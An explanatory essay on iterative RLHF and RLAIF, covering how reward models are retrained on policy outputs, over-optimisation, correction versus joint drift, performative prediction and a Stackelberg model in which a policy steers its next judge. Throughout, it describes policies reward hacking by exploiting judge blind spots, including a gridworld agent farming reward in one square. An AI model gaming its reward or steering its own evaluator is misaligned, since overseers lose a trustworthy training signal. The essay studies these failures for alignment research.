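# Retraining reward models on policy outputs: correction or joint drift in iterative RLHF and RLAIF

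## How a reward model is retrained on a policy's outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will pick, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The model that scores the responses, called the judge, is usually a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number, though some developers prompt an ordinary language model to grade instead.

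Training changes what the policy writes, and a reward model trained on the old policy's outputs may score the new ones inaccurately. Many developers therefore train in rounds. In each round, they sample new responses from the policy, label them, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists early versions of Claude and Llama 2 among the models trained in several such rounds. Developers hope that each round corrects the reward model's errors. But a reward model retrained on the policy's outputs could also start giving high scores to whatever the policy now writes, until the two models converge on a standard that people never endorsed.

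### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is retrained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. Developers collect comparisons because both people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is relative. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong, in which case the "chosen" one is only the less bad of the two.

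A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns these comparisons into scores. Suppose every response has some hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Write each strength as exp(r), where r can be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

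where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model supplies r. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, it gives the label a probability of about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

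This loss depends only on the differences between scores, as Lambert notes in deriving it, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the average scores in rounds one and four are not comparable, because different reward models produced them. The loss also requires a single number to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists among the weaknesses of preference data. The label does not record why a response was preferred, so if the chosen responses tend to be both more accurate and longer, the reward model can reduce the loss by learning to favor either accuracy or length.

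### What the policy maximises

The policy then trains by reinforcement learning: it generates responses, receives scores, and shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. In the standard form it maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π₀ a frozen reference model, normally the policy's own starting checkpoint. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference. To estimate it, developers sample responses from the policy, take the log-probability of each under the policy and under the reference, and average the difference. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

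Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the exact solution to this objective. The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small scoring error can therefore have a large effect when β is small. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference, but the judge scores one of them half a point too high, the optimal policy produces the overrated response 1.6 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as often when β is 0.1.

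The penalty is no longer as widely used as it was. Lambert reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 omit it when training agents to use tools over many steps. Rewards in such training often come from a program that verifies the result, which is much harder to over-exploit than a learned judge. The penalty still serves its original purpose where a reward model does the scoring.

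### Why an old judge becomes unreliable

According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), that job is mainly to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. This region is limited because the reward model was trained on the starting policy's responses. The parameters that best fit human preferences on those responses typically stop being the best fit for the current policy's responses after the first training step. If the reward model is too simple to represent human judgement exactly, more labels on the starting policy's responses do not close the gap, because the model uses its limited capacity to fit the responses that policy was likely to produce.

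Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which an "answer" is a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs from the current policy that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy starts high and drops quickly as the policy moves. The true reward rises for a while and then falls.

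Researchers call it over-optimisation when the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In overfitting, by contrast, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 9*, an over-optimised policy also scores well on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures. The policy has often found a blind spot, a kind of response that the judge scores wrongly, usually because the judge's training data contained few examples of it.

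Human raters are too expensive to use at every training step, so most measurements of over-optimisation use a substitute. In the set-up that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced in 2023, the substitute is a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores are called the gold reward. They train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then train the policy against one of these. The small model's score rises throughout policy training, while the gold reward peaks and then declines.

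Developers have several remedies. They can raise β and accept a policy that changes less. They can reweight the old preference pairs, as Ackermann and colleagues do, so that those most typical of the current policy count for more. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it can only change how much each of the starting policy's responses counts. They can also collect labels on the current policy's responses.

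### One round, step by step

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out this last remedy as an algorithm that starts from a policy already trained to imitate example answers. Each round runs as follows.

1. The policy from the previous round generates two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeller marks the better response in each pair.
3. The developers combine the new pairs with some, all or none of the pairs from earlier rounds.
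4. A reward model, starting from the same initial checkpoint every time and with a freshly initialised scoring layer, trains on the combined pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. The policy, from whichever checkpoint the developers choose, trains against the new reward model under the KL penalty.

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe the same cycle but begin it at the reward model. People label the new pairs, which are always added to the old ones. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses an AI labeller instead. The policy generates four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranks them, the rankings are added to the existing data, and reinforcement learning starts again from the initial model.

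Rounds vary widely in length. The kind of human-data contract Lambert describes delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its judge at every training iteration, just before the judge scores that iteration's outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) makes light updates to the reward model while the policy trains.

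### Who labels the fresh samples

Information from outside the two models can enter at step 2, where four kinds of labeller are in use. The method is called RLHF when people supply the labels and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI model does. The steps after labelling can be identical. Published papers use these terms more loosely. For example, *Alignment Tampering* calls its procedure iterative RLHF, although GPT-4.1 does the ranking, which makes it RLAIF under the definition used here.

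Price explains much of the move to AI labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Random disagreement among labellers tends to cancel out as preference pairs accumulate, but a consistent bias appears in every batch, and each round of policy training gives the policy another chance to exploit it.

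The best-known form of RLAIF is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022 in the paper that introduced the term RLAIF. People write a list of principles. A language model then receives a prompt, two responses and a principle from the list, and picks the response that better fits the principle. Human judgement enters through the wording of the principles, which the model interprets in each case.

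The labels can also come from the models already in the loop. In self-rewarding designs, a single language model writes and grades the responses, which is risky because language models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, keep a separate reward model but retrain it without a labeller. After each policy update, they pair the new policy's response with the old policy's response to the same prompt and label the new one as better, on the grounds that the update optimised the policy for the current reward model. They discard pairs in which that reward model confidently scores the older response higher. The reward model's scores therefore guide the policy's training, determine the labels indirectly through the policy, and filter those labels, with no outside judgement added. Their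 policy still improved, with its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark graded by GPT-4, rising from 23.1% to 54.1%.

Finally, a program can do the labelling for some tasks. In mathematics, the response with the correct final answer is labelled as the better one. Lambert's example from instruction-following is a request for a poem in which each sentence begins with the letter g. A few lines of code can check that condition, but they don't measure the poem's quality.

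### What to keep from earlier rounds

A pipeline also depends on two more choices, and Wolf and colleagues compare the options for both in simulation. The first is what to do with old data. Developers can train the new reward model on only the latest pairs, on all pairs so far, or on a sample from every round that keeps the total constant. Keeping all pairs preserves evidence about kinds of response that the policy no longer produces, but training takes more compute each round. Developers can also keep the old reward models and average their scores.

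The second concerns the policy's starting point. If the policy restarts from its original checkpoint, it loses both the gains and the bad habits from earlier rounds, and only the reward model retains information from them. If it continues from the latest checkpoint, it keeps both. Developers can also blend the weights of the two checkpoints. Continuing tends to move the anchor of the KL penalty as well, because developers often measure divergence from the policy at the start of the current round. The policy may then stay close to its starting point in each round but end up far from the original model after many rounds. Ackermann and colleagues move the anchor on purpose, reasoning that their updated reward model is now accurate near the latest policy, and acknowledge that this weakens the penalty.

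### Correction and joint drift

Wolf and colleagues ask whether repeated rounds resolve over-optimisation, postpone it, or set off a cycle in which it returns in different forms. Answering this requires an outside reference, which is a source of verdicts that does not change when the policy or the judge trains, such as independent human labels or a unit test for code. Correction is retraining that brings the judge's verdicts closer to the outside reference on the policy's current outputs. Joint drift is change that makes the policy and judge agree more with each other but no more, or less, with the outside reference.

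Agreement between policy and judge cannot distinguish correction from joint drift, because both hypotheses predict that it will rise. Policy training is designed to raise agreement. Retraining the judge on pairs in which the newest policy's response always wins, as Shi and colleagues do, also raises it.

One can distinguish correction from joint drift by sampling pairs of responses from the current policy, having the outside reference label the better response in each pair, and counting how often the old and retrained reward models match those labels. Suppose the old model matches on 62% of the pairs. If the retrained model matches on 74%, retraining has corrected it. If it matches on 60% while giving the policy's responses increasingly high scores, the reward model and policy have drifted together. Both reward models must be tested on the same pairs because a policy's responses grow more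 alike as it settles into one style, which makes the comparisons harder. A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall from one round to the next even if the model is no worse.

A second reward model can miss errors that it shares with the first. Anthropic's researchers once split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. The second model exposes errors specific to the first model's training sample, but it doesn't expose bias in the labels themselves, because both halves will contain it.

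For tasks with definite answers, a judge's rewards can easily be compared with the policy's true accuracy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 samples from each training run against an answer key that the judge had no access to. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, which is good evidence that the policy had not found a way to inflate its score. Most of what people want from a language model has no answer key. For these tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgements held out from training, together with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Human judges are also an imperfect reference, because their preferences shift during and after labelling.

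Retraining can spread an AI labeller's misreading of a principle such as "be concise but complete" to both the reward model and the policy. Similar principles do appear in training. A grading rubric that Lambert reproduces, for example, rewards a response for "avoiding unnecessary or irrelevant details" and leaves the grader to decide which details those are. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Most people would be happy with three sentences telling them to blot it, rinse it in cold water, and keep it away from hot water, which can shrink the wool. But suppose the labeller takes "complete" to mean covering every related matter and "concise" to mean writing in short fragments. In the first round, it prefers a clipped list of eighteen points, including silk, carpets and the cost of dry cleaning, to the three sentences. The reward model learns this reading, and the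 policy starts writing lists. By the third round, nearly every pair compares two lists, the longer one usually wins, and the reward model predicts the labels almost perfectly, even though the person who asked would reject the reading it shares with the policy.

Even human judgements depend on how developers ask for them. Lambert observes that average users comparing answers side by side favour longer, complete ones, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. A rater skimming two answers might well choose the list that they would find useless with the jumper in hand. If careful raters took over in the third round, they would be choosing between lists of eighteen and twenty-two points. The judge would learn from their labels that shorter lists are better, but none of the new pairs would include the three-sentence answer.

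## What new preference labels can and cannot correct, in theory

The rule by which a reward model learns from labels explains why even careful raters could not rescue the three-sentence answer about the jumper, and how a correct label can leave an error unchanged or make it worse.

### The effect of a single label

Suppose a judge scores a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. For a pair A and B, let p be the probability that the judge gives to A winning. Let y be the label, which is 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 if the labeller picks B. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the weights gives

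gradient = (p − y) × (features of A − features of B).

Each training step subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small step size, from the weights. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. A label has no effect if the judge already predicted it exactly, or if the two responses have the same features. Neural networks learn their own features, but the same formula applies if the feature difference is replaced by the difference between the gradients of the two scores.

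In a simple example, a judge scores responses on two features, quality and style, each with weight 1, but people care only about quality. Response A has quality 0 and style 1.5, and response B has quality 1 and style 0. The judge scores A at 1.5 and B at 1, which gives A a 62% chance of winning, although people would pick B. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 0.5 for each source of the label.

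| Source of the label | Label | Quality weight | Style weight | Judge's probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | none | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| A person | B | 1.31 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| The judge's own pick | A | 0.81 | 1.28 | 0.75 |
| The judge's own probability | 0.62 for A | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |

With the human label, p − y is 0.62, and the feature difference is −1 for quality and 1.5 for style, so the gradient is −0.62 for quality and 0.93 for style. Subtracting half the gradient from the weights raises the quality weight and lowers the style weight enough that this single label reverses the reward model's preference.

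When the judge labels the pair itself, the weights move the other way. It rounds its 62% confidence in A up to 100%, and training then raises its confidence to reduce the 38-point gap. Two more such updates would take its confidence in A to 86%, though nobody has looked at either response. If the judge uses its 62% as a soft label instead, the label matches the prediction and the weights don't change. Drawing the label at random, with a 62% chance of A, also changes nothing on average, because the frequent small steps towards A cancel the rarer large steps towards B.

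The update is larger when the judge was more wrong. If it already gave the chosen response a probability of 0.99, the label moves the weights by only a hundredth of the feature difference, multiplied by the step size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this implicit hard-example mining and says the largest updates come from pairs with similar scores, but the formula gives even larger updates for pairs that the judge gets confidently wrong. A serious error therefore takes few labels to correct once a suitable pair turns up.

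### Contrast within pairs

If both responses instead have a style of 1.5, with qualities still at 0 and 1, the style difference is zero, so the pair can't change the style weight, whatever the label. If people pick the better response only 73% of the time, the judge with weights 1 and 1 predicts exactly that rate, so the average gradient for the quality weight is also zero. This judge would pass any accuracy test on such pairs despite its style error. Policy training tends to produce these pairs, because a policy rewarded for a style soon writes everything in that style.

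Labeling only one kind of pair isn't enough either. Suppose people label the original pair repeatedly, choosing B 73% of the time. Each update is a multiple of the same feature difference, so the two weights can only move along a line, and they settle at about 1.46 for quality and 0.31 for style. The judge now agrees with people about A and B, but it still rewards style and would rank a response with quality 0 and style 6 above B. Adding pairs with equal quality and different style corrects this. People split evenly on these pairs, while the original judge expected the more stylish response to win 82% of the time, so training on the new labels lowers the style weight. With both kinds of pair in the data, the weights settle at 1 for quality and 0 for style.

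Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With d features and n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). But their measure weights the error in each direction by how much the compared pairs differ in that direction. If the pairs never differ in some direction, an error there counts as zero, and the data put no limit on its size. In one of their examples, the two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them can reveal only the second weight. They suggest looking for pairs that differ in the directions past comparisons cover least.

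Contrast can also mislead when two features always occur together. If the better response is also the more stylish one, a correct human label raises the reward model's weights on both features. Experiments with planted biases create this situation on purpose. Contrast can be too crude to teach anything subtle. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn preferences about format or refusals but not about truthfulness.

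### Samples that reach the blind spot

Gaps in the data matter because policy training favours responses with high scores, even when those scores are wrong. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response the reward model scores highest falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the model was trained on. A more cautious policy judges each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data, and its shortfall on the same problem shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical substitute for this caution.

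Retraining in rounds instead lets the policy move to the overrated response and then collects labels there. This can fix an error only after the policy has found it, and the policy may then find others.

This happened when Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model for counselling replies. During a first training run, a separate language model had listed 20 undesirable habits that the reward model appeared to reward, such as stacking several questions in one reply. The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs in which a reply with none of these habits was preferred to a reply with at least one, and added them to roughly 30,000 original examples based on psychologists' judgements. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, its reward again kept rising while its score on MindEval,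 a counselling benchmark graded by a language model, rose and then fell. The habits that emerged were mostly different from those in the first run. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not indicate that the problem would recur.

This is a somewhat unfair test of retraining, because no psychologist labelled the new pairs. A response also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model to qualify as the preferred reply, so any error missing from the list of 20 could carry over into the new labels.

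### A labeller who does not share the error

New human labels don't correct a bias that people share with the judge to the same degree. In the earlier example, if style sways people exactly as much as it sways the judge, they will choose A over B 62% of the time. The judge already predicts 62%, so the average gradient is zero, as it was when the judge supplied its own soft labels.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out how far this goes. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater picks one response equal

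default + attention × difference in true reward,

where the true reward is the verdict the rater would reach after taking in everything relevant, and the default covers habits such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers. If each response has a fixed amount of default appeal, a Bradley-Terry reward model can fit the labels perfectly. What it learns is true reward plus default appeal, and it ranks a pair wrongly whenever the appeal outweighs the part of the true difference that raters noticed. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. Xing proves that any set of choice frequencies is compatible with any true reward, given suitable defaults, so something other than the labels has to separate the two.

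Low attention causes problems even when raters have no default. Raters may split evenly because two responses are equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that takes work to find. An even split removed the mistaken style weight above, but it would also remove the weight on a real merit that raters failed to notice. The number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so raters who are a tenth as attentive must supply a hundred times as many labels.

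Uneven attention can make a reward model rank responses wrongly even when most people choose the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is easy to see, while A's advantage over either is hard to see. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three pairs ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises B's score above A's. A second judge trained on the same labels would also rank B first.

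### A guarantee with truthful labels

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that retraining works when samples, contrast and labeller are all favourable. The proof covers a loop very like the one developers use. Each round adds one labelled pair from the current policy, keeps all earlier pairs, and computes the exact best policy for the refitted reward model. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward.

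Unusually, when several reward functions fit the labels about equally well, refitting in this loop is biased towards those that predict a higher payoff. This makes the policy try responses that might be good, so its samples don't depend on the direction in which the policy was already moving.

After T rounds, the total shortfall compared with the best policy grows only about as fast as √T. The average shortfall per round therefore falls towards zero, and a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. However, the growth rate has a multiplier of exp(2R + R/β), where R limits the size of the reward weights and β is the KL coefficient. With R equal to 1, the multiplier is about 20 when β is 1 and about 160,000 when β is 0.1. Chen and colleagues describe a variant that pairs one response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It avoids this exponential factor, at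 least when the rewards of the possible responses are unrelated to one another. Pairing across rounds can also provide contrast when a policy's own responses have become alike.

### Where repeated retraining settles

Retraining in rounds is a case of performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models whose predictions change the data they are later used on. A survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes slow. In a training pipeline, the judge is the predictive model. Deploying it means training a policy against it, and the resulting data are labelled pairs of that policy's outputs.

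The framework distinguishes two desirable properties of such a model. A judge is performatively stable if it best fits the data it brings about, so that retraining on that data returns the same judge. It is performatively optimal if no other judge would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it brings about. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point when

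sensitivity × smoothness < curvature.

Sensitivity is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Smoothness is how strongly a shift in the data can change the loss's gradient, so despite the name, a larger value means a less smooth loss. Curvature is a lower bound on how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sensitivity × smoothness / curvature. Retraining therefore converges if this ratio is below 1, a condition more easily met when the data change little in response to the model and the loss rises steeply around its minimum.

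In RLHF, a high KL coefficient lowers the sensitivity, because the same change in scores then moves the policy less. When the responses in each pair have identical style, the loss has no curvature in the style weight, so the data don't constrain that weight. Large reward models don't satisfy the curvature condition in any case. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the framework to them by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The basic framework also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. This assumption fits a pipeline that restarts the policy from the original checkpoint and discards old pairs, but not one that continues from the latest checkpoint, since that policy still carries the effects of earlier judges.

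Even where retraining converges, it can converge to the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a very small example. With convenient numbers, it has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, a data value z, and the loss

−θz + θ²/2.

Deploying θ produces the data value z = 0.8θ. For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8. A model that starts at θ = 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, and approaches zero. Smoothness and curvature are both 1 here, so the convergence condition holds. Substituting z = 0.8θ into the loss gives −0.3θ² for a deployed model. Although each retraining minimizes the loss on the latest data, the loss after deployment rises from −0.30 to −0.19 to −0.12 over the first two retrainings, and it is highest at the stable point, θ = 0.

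If the data reacted less strongly, with a factor below 0.5 instead of 0.8, the stable point in this example would be the best one. More generally, Miller and colleagues show that below half the convergence threshold, and under a further condition on how the data shift, the loss of a deployed model is convex, so standard search methods can find the optimum. They compare a stable model to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and can't tell whether their ideas are reasonable outside it.

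The two-feature judge can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose that style comes at the expense of quality, and that a judge with a weight of 1 on each has trained the policy to write only stylish responses. People label pairs of these responses by quality, the judge predicts their labels as well as possible, and retraining changes nothing. A judge with weights of 1 on quality and 0 on style would predict the labels equally well and would train a better policy, but these pairs give no reason to switch to it because both responses in each pair are stylish. Developers can confirm that a judge is stable by retraining it once on its own policy's pairs, but to confirm that it is optimal, they would have to know what the policy would have written under every other judge. The policy could also, in principle, choose outputs that steer the next judge's parameters.

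Performative optimality doesn't guarantee agreement with people, because the loss only compares the judge with the labels it is trained on. If those labels are the judge's own probabilities, every judge is stable, and the most confident judge has the lowest loss, whether or not it is right. A judge that gives A a 62% probability has a loss of 0.66 on its own soft label, while one that gives A 99% has a loss of 0.06.

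### The guarantee for self-rewarding training

A proof about training without outside labels therefore needs careful reading. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantee for self-rewarding language models. In most experiments with such models, the model is prompted to grade its own responses, but the theory uses a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response.

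Under the formula for the optimal policy, the ideal update then makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β, or to its square when β is 1. Suppose β is 1 and a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Whichever answer is correct, the first rises to 46%, 58%, 73% and 89% over four rounds, and the second ends at 11%.

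Real training has only a limited number of samples, and the theorem deals with the resulting errors. It assumes that the model class contains the ideal updated model. It also assumes that on every prompt and in every round, the model gives its favourite response a probability of at least c, and that the favourite leads the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least m. Let n be the number of pairs per round and T the number of rounds. Let κ be the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite response, so that κ is large when the model is unsure. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

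1/(m δ √n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

The part containing κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model, whereas a single round fails in the hardest cases at a rate of at least about √(κ/n), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the minimum confidence c covers all rounds, including the starting model, so 1/c can never be smaller than κ. The first term in the brackets is therefore at least as large as √κ, and no number of further rounds can reduce the bracketed expression to less than half of its value after one round. The assumption is also hard to meet for long responses. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs per round, 1/√(nc) is then about 1.9. Unless the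 favourite leads by a wide margin on every prompt, the theorem's upper limit on a share of prompts is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

No human label, true reward or answer key appears in the theorem's assumptions or conclusion. Success means that the model is confident in whichever response the final model rates highest, so a model that answered every question wrongly with complete certainty would count as a perfect success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They also suggest that the process protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the proof only rules out a persistent lack of confidence. It shows that policy and judge come to agree, which is equally compatible with correction and joint drift.

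Growing confidence can still improve a model if its most common answer is right more often than a randomly sampled one. Suppose the most common answer is right on 70% of questions and a random sample on 55%. Training the model to always give its most common answer raises accuracy from 55% to 70%. Further rounds don't raise accuracy, and the model now gives the same wrong answer every time on each of the remaining 30% of questions.

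## How a policy shapes its next judge, in theory

Developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs, so changing the policy also changes the scores it later receives. Ordinary training ignores this effect because it treats the current reward model as fixed until the next one replaces it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) blames this omission for failures of iterative training and proposes restoring the effect to the policy's objective. Older work on learned rewards treats the same influence as a danger to remove.

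### The policy as leader

Gauthier and colleagues model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then plays its best response. The policy leads by fixing which outputs it will write, and the reward model follows by fitting the labels on those outputs. A leader that can predict the follower's response can take it into account when choosing its move.

Which player leads is a modelling choice. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which concerns agents that learn a model of their environment, develops versions with either the policy or the learned model as the leader. In both, the follower should learn much faster than the leader. Treating the policy as the leader therefore suits pipelines that train the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates.

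*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts from the reward model instead and looks for one that is robust to the policy trained against it. Under this framing, the ordinary loop is already the right procedure. The policy acts as an adversary that finds the reward model's biggest error, which people then label.

### Splitting the gradient

Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Let J(θ, φ) be the usual policy objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. Let φ*(θ) be the reward-model parameters that best fit the labels on the policy's responses. The policy's objective after retraining is then

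F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

Since θ appears twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest of the gradient the parameter-steering gradient. It is the effect of a policy change on the reward model, multiplied by the effect of that reward model change on the policy's score.

To find dφ*/dθ, they use the fact that the reward model's loss has zero slope at its minimum. When θ changes, the slope at the old minimum is no longer zero, and φ* has to move until it is. This gives

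dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · M,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to φ, and M records how the slope changes with θ. H measures curvature. The flatter the loss, the further the same change in the data moves the parameters.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, turn this into a statement about individual responses. They measure how the fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. For a response y, the influence is

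I(y) = −H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on y).

Making the policy more likely to write y has the same effect as giving y more weight in the reward model's training data. The steering gradient is therefore an ordinary policy gradient for an additional reward, and the two rewards add up to what Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward:

r̃(y) = r(y) + ḡ · I(y).

Here ḡ is the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's responses. The second term measures how much the retrained model's average score for the policy's responses would rise if y were given extra weight.

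The simplest possible reward model gives every response the same score c, fitted to true utility U by squared error. It provides no signal for ordinary policy training. But extra weight on a response y pulls c towards U(y), so the influence of y on c is U(y) − c. The average gradient of the score with respect to c is 1, so the effective reward is c + (U(y) − c) = U(y). A policy trained on the effective reward would therefore be trained on true utility, even though the reward model gives every response the same score.

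The same cancellation occurs for any reward model that is a weighted sum of features plus a constant and is fitted by squared error without regularisation. Such a model's average score on its training data equals the average label, so maximising its next average score means maximising the average label. If the labels are right, this is a strong argument for foresight.

The argument is weaker for preference pairs. Gauthier and colleagues extend the derivation to Bradley-Terry training by pairing each policy response with one from a fixed reference policy, and the effective reward keeps its form. But pairs determine only the difference between two scores, while the policy's objective contains the score of its own response. That score can rise because the retrained reward model scores both responses higher, even if the policy wins no more comparisons.

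If the reward model fits every label exactly, no example influences its parameters and the steering term is zero. So in this theory, foresight matters only where the reward model can't match the labels, for example because it is too simple.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when ordinary training fails to reach the leader's best outcome. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and they write that retraining on the resulting data "reinforces the very errors being exploited".

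Training on a truthful label for an overrated response lowers that response's score, so it is not obvious why retraining should fail to correct such errors. The paper's appendix gives a different account, in which the reward model does correct the error, but the policy has by then moved to another region where the scores are wrong.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar result in a gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. True performance fell after new preferences arrived, then recovered in later rounds. After 1,800 preferences, the data contained many pairs in which the preferred path crossed more tomato squares, so the reward model learned to reward every entry into a tomato square. The true reward counts only the first visit, when the agent waters the plant. The policy stayed in one square and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

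Gauthier and colleagues' linear example shows a third mechanism. A "response" is a list of 50 numbers. True utility peaks at 10 when the first three numbers are 2 and the other 47 are 0, and it falls off quickly in every direction. The reward model is a weighted sum of the numbers, so it can't represent a peak. Its weights start near 1 for the three useful numbers and near 0 for the rest, with random errors of about 0.1. The 47 errors on the useless numbers are individually small, but as a vector they are about 40% as long as the three useful weights. A penalty on large numbers stands in for the KL penalty.

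Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy put more and more into the 47 useless numbers, and true utility fell. An idealised version, in which the policy finds its exact best response each round, shows why truthful labels don't help. The best response to a linear reward model is a multiple of its weights. Training on that response adds another multiple of them, so every weight changes by the same factor. The useless weights therefore keep their original ratio to the useful ones, however many truthful labels are added.

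Gauthier and colleagues prove that this process settles beyond the best point on its line. With the simulation's constants and errors of typical size, true utility is about 3.9 where the process settles, compared with about 6 at the best point on the line and 10 at the peak.

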